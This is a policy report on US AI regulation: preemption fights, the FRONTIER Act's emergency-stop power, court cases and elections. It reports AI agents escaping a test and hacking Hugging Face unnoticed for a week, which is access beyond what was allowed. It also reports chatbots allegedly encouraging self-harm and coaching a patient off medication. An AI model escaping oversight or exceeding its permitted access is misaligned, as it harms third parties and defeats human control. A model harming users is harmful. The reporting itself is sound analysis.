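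Blocking a bill is easier than passing one because supporters have to win at every stage and opponents at only one. A committee chair can decline to hold a hearing, the Speaker can keep a bill off the House floor, 41 senators can usually prevent a final vote, and the president can veto a bill that passes both chambers. Inaction on preemption also favors safety advocates because if Congress passes no AI law, California, New York and Illinois keep theirs. But companies that fail to attach preemption to one must-pass bill can try again with the next, so advocates have to block it each time.

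### The moratorium and the 99 to 1 vote

The first serious attempt to override state AI laws came in 2025, in a large budget bill. The House version would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed at AI. This was full preemption, which displaces state laws on a subject however strict they are, whereas floor preemption displaces only those weaker than the federal standard. The moratorium was especially drastic because it offered no federal safety rules to replace the state ones.

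The budget bill was an attractive place for the moratorium because the Senate could pass the bill by a simple majority, without the usual 60 votes. But provisions in such a bill have to concern the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, made the moratorium a condition of receiving federal broadband money.

Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so opponents needed Republican votes. Forty attorneys general from both parties and seventeen Republican governors wrote to Congress against the moratorium, and child safety groups, musicians and AI safety groups also fought it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned it and joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in proposing to remove the moratorium. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

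Fewer senators opposed preemption than the vote count suggests, since Cruz voted to remove the provision after his compromise collapsed. AI safety groups were also not mainly responsible for the provision's defeat. Blackburn was mainly concerned about children online and about musicians, whose voices a Tennessee law protects from AI imitation. The moratorium threatened many kinds of state law, so people with no interest in catastrophic risk had reasons to oppose it. Most of them would have much less reason to oppose a bill that displaced only frontier safety laws.

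If the moratorium had passed, advocates would have lost the option of working through the states and gained nothing in return. Their next move might have shown whether they had focused on domestic politics because they didn't need foreign help or because they thought it was useless. Since they won, they didn't have to choose a new approach.

A second attempt, through the fiscal 2026 defense bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). President Trump then acted without Congress.

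### What the White House could do alone

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also denied states with "onerous" AI laws some funds from a $42.5 billion broadband program, but only money for purposes other than building networks.

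Under such an order, federal officials can sue a state, and they can attach conditions to a grant if Congress has given them the discretion. They cannot void the state's laws, because the Constitution makes federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law, and an executive order is neither. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". California's SB 53 took effect as planned, three weeks after the order.

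The order could still influence legislators who feared being sued or losing money. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law based on notices to consumers, before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". But Colorado had already postponed the original law in 2025, so federal pressure was probably not the only cause.

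On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws with a "minimally burdensome national standard", which the president could not do himself. The request came in a legislative framework that had no legal force. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Schruers, of the trade group CCIA, welcomed it but warned that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge", Broadband Breakfast reported.

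On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the statement, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Courts recognize implied preemption, for example when a company cannot obey both a state law and a federal law. But a policy statement only explains how an agency understands the law, and judges can disagree. EPIC told the FTC that the agency had no authority to preempt state law.

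The FTC's theory also fits some state laws better than others. The FTC could at least argue that its own rules on deceptive practices covered some of the discrimination that Colorado's original act addressed. It would have more trouble finding a federal scheme that conflicts with a duty to publish a plan for catastrophic risks, because Congress has never enacted such a scheme.

### The June draft

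Trahan and Obernolte published the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026 as a 269-page discussion draft. Unlike the moratorium, it offered federal rules in exchange for preemption. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and hire licensed auditors every six months. The draft also authorized $100 million a year over three years for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests models, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

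In return, states could not have enforced laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, though they could still have regulated how people and companies used AI. The audit and transparency duties would have expired along with the freeze unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

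The proposal would have displaced existing state laws as well as new ones, so the word "freeze" understates it. Trahan's office listed a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general enforcing the federal standard. Roll Call pointed out that the draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it.

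Unions, consumer groups and AI safety groups immediately objected to the draft bill. ARI's president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, said it would turn a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed preempting state laws. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that two technology trade groups supported the draft, while the Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

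In their letter of 16 June, Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". They were concerned about where development ends and use begins. If a state barred chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves, it would say that it was regulating use, but a company that had to retrain its model to comply could argue that the state was regulating development. If judges accepted such arguments, the freeze would block many more state laws than its sponsors intended.

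### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan moved the draft's safety rules into a separate bill, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold the states set. It sorts these developers into tiers by their revenue and AI development spending over the previous three years, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

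| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier developer** | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| **Large** | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly compliance audit; register with the Commerce Department |
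| **Very large** | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment, with a report at least every six months |

The bill counts spending, so it covers laboratories that invest heavily but sell little. The states' $500 million revenue threshold would miss these laboratories. The bill's yearly audit clause reuses wording from New York's first draft and the Illinois law.

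Other parts are stricter than any state law. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company could no longer comply by following a weak plan of its own. For very large developers, the licensed verifier would judge whether the plan was good enough, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This would be hard to judge, because verifiers would have to weigh faster drug discovery, for example, against a small chance of an engineered epidemic. But they would be assessing the risk itself, which the auditors in Illinois will not do.

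Unlike California's SB 53, the bill also makes the theft of a model's weights a reportable incident even if no one has been hurt. A company that broke the main rules could owe $1 million per violation for each day it continued, so a 100-day violation could cost $100 million. Courts could order compliance, and state attorneys general who opted in could bring cases.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would do little about military AI. The bill also lacks the June draft's whistleblower protections.

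### The power to stop a model

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and it defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does.

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. The developer would then have ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed on a new finding.

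Orders would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer could not evade an order by releasing a close copy. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a person who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. Developers could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but they could challenge a provisional order there only by claiming that the law itself was unconstitutional.

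This comes closer to a power to halt a frontier model than any other major American bill on such models since the release bans failed in California and New York. It isn't a red line, because it forbids no capability in advance and leaves each decision to one official. The Secretary "may" issue an order but doesn't have to, even after a licensed verifier reports that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" in September, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, and a secretary serving under him might never use the power.

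Section 8 would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from improvised bans, but it would leave the public with no federal alternative if the Secretary refused to act.

### Section 9(b) and the change to a floor

Section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors, and set rules for how their own agencies buy and use AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as the section's targets.

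The bill is narrower than the June draft. California's law on summaries of training data would probably survive, because it doesn't concern catastrophic risk. But the bill drops the draft's three-year limit, so states could regain their powers over frontier safety only if Congress changed the law.

The bill leaves room for disputes because it doesn't define "new". If the word means any duty adopted after the federal law, existing state laws might survive, contrary to the sponsors' intent. If it means any duty that federal law doesn't impose, a state might be able to keep a rule that exactly copies the federal one. The clause on incident reporting covers "an AI model" of any size, but the federal reporting duty applies only to frontier developers. A state could therefore lose the power to make a smaller developer report stolen weights, even though no federal rule would require the report.

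Large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish their frameworks and arrange an audit, but Section 9 has no delayed start. Unless Congress changed this, California could lose its framework requirement before the federal one began.

Section 9(b) would stop states from requiring developers to get a certificate or other approval before release, but it does not clearly cover a state ban on releasing dangerous models. A ban like SB 1047's is not a disclosure, audit or reporting rule. Companies would surely argue that such a ban conflicted with the federal power to issue emergency orders, and a court might agree. As written, though, the bill would more clearly override the modest state laws that passed than the stricter provisions that governors blocked.

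On 19 November, after the midterms, Trahan published an outline that would replace full preemption with floor preemption, which would override only state laws less protective than the federal one. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Trahan was prepared to advance the bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. She had not published the full text by the end of November.

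### One audit law under five federal policies

Illinois's SB 315 shows what these differences would mean in practice. Suppose Illinois later required the auditor who checks compliance each year to also judge whether a developer's safety framework was adequate.

A company with $600 million in annual revenue and $3 billion in AI spending over three years would be large enough to fall under the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit requirement, but too small to need a licensed verifier.

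| Federal policy | Current Illinois audit | Stricter Illinois audit | Federal audit of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| **House moratorium, 2025** | Unenforceable for ten years | Unenforceable for ten years | None |
| **Executive Order 14365** | In force, with a risk of lawsuits and lost funds | In force, with the same risks | None |
| **June 2026 draft** | Displaced for three years | Displaced for three years | Every six months, for three years |
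| **FRONTIER Act, July 2026** | Displaced with no end date | Displaced with no end date | Yearly, on compliance only |
| **Trahan's outline, November 2026** | Stands if more protective than federal law | Probably stands | Yearly, if she keeps the July audit |

The table follows the sponsors' view that Section 9(b) applies to existing laws. On that view, the July bill would change little about today's Illinois audit, since the company would get a similar federal one. But Illinois could no longer improve on the federal rule by requiring a stricter audit, in which an outsider judges the company's framework. Federal law would require that only of much larger companies.

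Floor preemption avoids that loss, but someone has to decide which law is more protective. A state might require audits twice as often as the federal law does but let auditors own shares in the companies they examine. Whether the state law was stronger would depend on whether a judge compared the two laws as a whole or clause by clause. Trahan could reduce lawsuits by specifying the method of comparison in the text and naming an official to apply it.

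### The case for one national standard

Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". The three frontier laws have converged, which weakens that argument, but there are better arguments for overriding state laws.

A model trained in California can cause harm in Ohio, where the legislature may have done nothing about it. The federal government can set one rule for the whole country. It also has intelligence agencies and weapons scientists with knowledge of biological and cyber threats that a state office in Albany lacks. Even Fiefia would leave such risks to the federal government.

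The FRONTIER Act also offers more protection than any state has enacted. An advocate in Illinois might reasonably trade a $1 million penalty and a compliance audit for daily federal penalties, minimum standards for frameworks and a power to stop a dangerous model. The trade looks worse if the law might go unenforced or become outdated. State attorneys general who had opted in could sue over missing audits, but they could not make the Secretary issue an emergency order. And if Congress had set the standards too low, states would have to wait for it to raise them.

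Butler wants Congress to identify the strongest state protections and match them. Ordinary conflict preemption would then handle cases where companies could not obey both state and federal law. Schruers wants a "harmonized national approach" and says preemption "for its own sake" isn't the objective, according to Keith. In principle, both could accept a strong federal law that states had little reason to exceed. But AI changes quickly, and a standard that looks strong in 2027 may not by 2029.

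Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that disclosure, transparency and outside auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. The two groups disagree about what happens to state laws. Companies gain much less from a federal law, and have less reason to support one, if states can still add stricter rules, but many safety groups and state lawmakers will oppose a bill that stops states from doing so. The floor in Trahan's outline makes her bill more attractive to safety advocates, but it may lose her the Republican votes that made the bill plausible.

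### The new Congress

A series of incidents has made more members of Congress interested in AI safety. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI did not notice for about a week. In September, ten House members from both parties, including Obernolte and Trahan, urged their leaders to take up AI bills immediately. According to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*, Speaker Mike Johnson had just told CNN that Congress was "less qualified" to write the rules than the people developing the technology. He then canceled a day of votes, and the House left early for a recess that lasted through the midterms.

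On 19 November, House members launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) describes it as the first of its kind. The caucus's co-chairs are Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that seven of the 26 founding members are Republicans.

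The caucus plans to promote bipartisan bills and, when an AI system causes a serious incident, to bring developers, independent experts and officials together to brief members. It can't issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor, so advocates mainly value it as a list of sympathetic offices and a place where Republicans can work on the subject despite the White House.

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December. It had addressed narrower harms, most notably with a 2025 law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. The FRONTIER Act remained a proposal. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a combined AI bill ready for a floor vote in December, but by then Trahan was rewriting it. The AI Kill Switch Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act had not become law either. Bills that have not passed lapse when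 the new Congress begins in January 2027, and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. They can hold hearings and pass Trahan's bill in the House without Republican help, but they will need at least four Republicans to end debate in the Senate. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives to override him, whereas the caucus began with seven Republicans.

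Democrats are also divided over which committees should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Senate Democrats kept Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. A special committee might prevent the delays that come from splitting bills among many committees, but it would need the power to send bills to the floor.

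At the panel on 1 December, Butler did not expect a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Fiefia was not confident of one. Schruers expected some federal action but doubted it would be comprehensive. Advocates are therefore likely to keep their state laws through 2027, unless Congress adds preemption to a must-pass bill or the courts strike the laws down.

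## Courts and attorneys general

Advocates who lose in a legislature can still go to court, where a judge cannot ignore a properly filed case the way a committee chair can ignore a bill. A lawsuit can also give them evidence and remedies that lawmakers rarely provide. During discovery, before trial, each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath, so a plaintiff can read a company's internal emails and test results. If she wins, the court can award damages or issue an injunction ordering the company to do something or to stop.

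Courts require more of a plaintiff than legislators require of a constituent. To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means she must have a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that lawyers and journalists who feared government surveillance lacked standing because they could not show that the surveillance was "certainly impending". State courts can be more lenient about standing, but a negligence claim there still requires an injury. The plaintiff must also show that the defendant broke an existing law, because a judge cannot write a licensing system for AI.

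If a company's staff believed that their next model had a 1 percent chance of helping someone start an epidemic, a woman who sued to stop the training would probably lose. She could not show that an epidemic was imminent, she would share the risk with everyone else, and no statute would forbid the training. After an epidemic she might have a strong case, but the damages could exceed everything the company owned. The threat of a lawsuit therefore deters a company less as the possible disaster gets larger.

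### Suits over deaths

The best-known liability suits concern people who died after long conversations with chatbots. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI app, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She argued that the app was a defective product and that its maker had failed to warn of its dangers. The defendants replied that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words.

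In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Orlando let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and she declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the case and no appeals court reviewed her decision. Other judges can follow her ruling but do not have to. Character.AI had stopped letting minors hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, while the suit was pending, although it also faced pressure from regulators and Congress.

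Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts", according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. OpenAI denies causing his death and blames his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of the product. Causation is often the hardest element to prove in such cases, because suicide usually has several causes and the defendant can point to the others. The suit appears not to have reached a verdict by November 2026.

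Public interest lawyers have turned these cases into a campaign. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that also worked on Garcia's case, announced three more suits against OpenAI on 16 October. One comes from the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they want damages and restrictions on children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party has verified its safety. If a court granted the restrictions, its injunction would impose an outside safety check before the public can use the product, which no state legislature has required of a frontier developer.

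In another suit, the parents of Bowen Wan try to use the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for how its models should behave, as evidence against the company. Wan, an Amazon engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after ChatGPT allegedly planned a 25-day schedule for coming off her medication. Under the Model Spec, users cannot override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on medical advice has less force. "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed," her parents allege in the complaint, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI had not answered in court when the outlet reported on the case.

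If that argument succeeds, the safety frameworks that states require could matter more than the small penalties for breaking them suggest. A plaintiff could compare the precautions a company promised for one danger with those it took for another. Companies could respond by publishing vaguer documents, which would defeat much of the disclosure laws' purpose.

### How far liability reaches toward catastrophe

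A few suits concern people who never used the chatbot. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleges that OpenAI's ChatGPT helped the accused gunman. According to her complaint, the chatbot "either defectively failed to connect the dots" or was never designed to recognize the threat. Many AI safety advocates imagine a disaster in a similar way, with a model helping one person hurt many others. A ruling that a developer owes strangers a duty of care in such a case would also bear on a case in which a model helped someone make a pathogen, while a ruling that the gunman's crime relieved the developer of responsibility would make that later claim much harder.

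OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 would be a good test of liability for software agents that escape control. Hugging Face has an obvious injury and could sue for negligence. It could also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, but would have to persuade a court that a company "intentionally" enters someone's computer when its agents do so without its knowledge. No one appears to have sued over the breach by early December. Companies that do business with each other often prefer to settle disputes quietly, and an advocacy group has no standing to sue on Hugging Face's behalf.

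The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that when a failure causes a small harm but could have caused a catastrophe, juries should be able to add punitive damages for the risk the company took. The developer of an escaped agent that does $1 million of damage might then owe far more than that. However, courts would have to accept estimates of disasters that did not happen, and the Supreme Court has limited how far punitive damages may exceed the harm to the plaintiff.

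### Musk's suit and two attorneys general

Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that the company he helped found had betrayed its charitable mission. He sought its leaders' removal, the reversal of its 2025 restructuring, and damages that news reports put at $134 billion or $150 billion. Advocates saw a chance to argue about safety in a case they could not have brought themselves. Encode, which had helped write California's frontier AI bills, filed an outside brief in December 2024 supporting Musk's request to halt the restructuring. Twelve former OpenAI employees filed another in April 2025, arguing that nonprofit control was essential to the mission.

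A judge can ignore such a brief, and the court did not rule on these arguments. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reported that the jurors answered questions only about these limits. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. He said he would appeal.

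Companies can also use discovery against advocates, as Encode learned in 2025. OpenAI sent it a subpoena that, according to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, demanded its private communications about SB 53. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics. A small nonprofit has to spend time and pay legal fees to answer a subpoena, even if it has nothing to hide.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California got more from OpenAI than Musk did, and without a trial. They supervise the charitable assets of OpenAI's nonprofit because it is a Delaware corporation headquartered in California, and they did not need to show any injury of their own. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that it planned to free its business from the nonprofit's control. A coalition of former employees, academics and nonprofits asked the attorneys general to stop the plan. In May 2025, after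 talks with both offices, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in charge.

On 28 October 2025, Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings said she would not object to OpenAI's revised plan, and California Attorney General Rob Bonta signed an agreement with the company. OpenAI's nonprofit appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's safety committee can order the business to hold back a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.

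On paper, this committee's power goes further than anything in the three states' frontier laws. But people inside OpenAI hold that power, and most of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the board of the business when the deal took effect. The attorneys general could demand these terms only because OpenAI began as a charity, so they can't demand the same of Google or Meta.

Consumer protection laws let attorneys general demand documents from ordinary companies before suing them, and sue on the public's behalf without finding an injured plaintiff. In August 2025, forty-four attorneys general warned AI companies that they would hold the companies accountable for harm to children. Florida has gone further and is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for reasons explained in a video that accompanies CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. For an advocate, persuading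 one attorney general can be more useful than a private lawsuit. But attorneys general usually act on deception or harm to consumers, so they too are better placed to punish a company for a chatbot's effect on a teenager than for the risks it takes with a future model.

### Anthropic's two limits on military use

In 2026, a dispute over Anthropic's own red lines reached the federal courts. The company had sold its Claude models to the military under a usage policy that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them as well.

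After Anthropic refused, Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its products. Hegseth ordered that the company be labeled a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department relied on two statutes.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition of a supply chain risk.

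The lawsuit forced the release of documents that show how the government reached its decision. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The day after the designation became final, the official who had written the memo emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. Lin treated the email as further evidence that security was a pretext.

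The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the other statute, upholding the designation 2 to 1 on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorized. The judges saw "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions, but thought the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes them. The department may therefore remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in military work, but other agencies may still buy it.

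Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, says she argued that Anthropic did meet the definition of a supply chain risk, but this is probably an error, since that would support the majority. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in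 favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Neither court said that the military must respect a supplier's limits. Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another vendor, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many. The two limits were also purely contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the military used Claude. A company could strengthen its limits by training the model to refuse, but the D.C. Circuit treated restrictions built into Claude as a reason to distrust it. In a brief supporting a rehearing, seventeen former national security officials warned that companies cannot keep safety commitments if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

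Anthropic could sue even over military AI, where advocates have little access at home, because it had a contract to lose and the government had punished it. Groups that had no contract and had not been punished could only file briefs. The American Civil Liberties Union did so, as did employees of OpenAI and Google, and even TechNet and CCIA, trade groups that oppose many state AI laws. If the department had quietly bought an unrestricted model from another company, perhaps nobody would have had standing to object.

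### Colorado rewrites its law

Companies can also use the courts to challenge regulation. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. On 9 April 2026, less than three months before the act was due to take effect, Musk's company xAI asked a federal court to block it. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April, through the task force that Executive Order 14365 created.

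Three days later, a magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing the act. The judge had not found anything wrong with the law, although McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* describes the order as a court blocking it. According to LexBlog, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had agreed to the pause because legislators were planning a rewrite. They introduced the replacement on 1 May, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May.

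Colorado's new law dropped the duty of reasonable care, the yearly impact assessments and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general (Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone*, 2026). From January 2027, companies must instead tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the system's role within 30 days and offer a human review where commercially reasonable. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation (The National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189*, 2026). Enforcement may be delayed, because by late October the federal court had approved a joint request that stops the attorney general from bringing enforcement actions for a set period.

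The suit may have shaped the new version of the act, although Polis had already asked for changes when he signed the original and had supported the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. The new version leaves out a provision on diversity that the Justice Department had challenged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* says that removing the disputed parts may also leave the court with nothing to decide. Colorado's experience shows that advocates can help write a law but cannot stop the attorney general, who is responsible for defending it, from agreeing not to enforce it.

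### The constitutional arguments

xAI made four claims against Colorado, which LawFuel lists. It said that the act was too vague, compelled speech, regulated companies outside the state, and denied equal protection by making exceptions for favored groups. The claims about speech and interstate commerce are the most likely to come up again in challenges to laws on frontier models.

The speech argument assumes that a model's output is the developer's expression. If it is, a law that makes the developer change the output to avoid discrimination forces the developer to express the state's views. Colorado could answer that it was regulating hiring and lending, and that employers must obey discrimination law even though hiring involves speech. Judge Conway's hesitation in Garcia's case shows that the assumption is also open to doubt.

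California's SB 53 raises a different speech question because it requires companies to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. Courts usually let states require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked a state law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that its estimate of catastrophic risk is also a contested opinion. California would reply that a safety framework describes precautions for a dangerous product, much as a chemical plant's emergency plan does. The state's argument is stronger for incident reports, which are mostly factual, than for risk assessments.

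The commerce argument rests on a doctrine that courts have drawn from Congress's power over interstate trade. A state may not favor local businesses over outsiders or impose burdens on interstate trade that clearly outweigh the local benefits. The Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork sold in the state comes from elsewhere. It is also hard to argue that SB 53 favors local businesses, since many of the companies it burdens are Californian. State laws are harder to defend when they conflict with foreign policy set by Congress, as in *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000).

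A Minnesota law may test a stricter kind of rule than the three frontier laws, because it prohibits something an AI system can do. It bans "nudification" technology, which makes realistic images of a person's intimate parts that were not in the original picture, and sets penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it restricted too much lawful speech. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) is unsympathetic to such apps but also argues that the law was not narrowly tailored.

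The federal court refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed on 4 September. The appeal could give states an early sign of how far they can go in banning an AI capability, though the judges might rule only on the delay.

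## Elections and campaign money

A company that dislikes a state AI law can challenge it in court, as xAI did in Colorado and Minnesota, or help elect the lawmakers who will write the next one. Before the midterm elections of November 2026, AI investors, executives and employees put tens of millions of dollars into congressional races. One network of donors wanted light federal rules that would override state laws, and a rival network wanted stricter rules. AI safety advocates lost their most expensive race, in New York, but they helped elect to Congress the legislators who had written two state AI laws.

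### How outside money works

Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or plan advertising with them. Super PACs must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Donors who want to stay anonymous can give to a nonprofit instead, but elections cannot be its main activity, which usually means it must spend less than half its money on them. Federal law bars foreign governments and organizations, including advocates' allies abroad, from spending on American elections.

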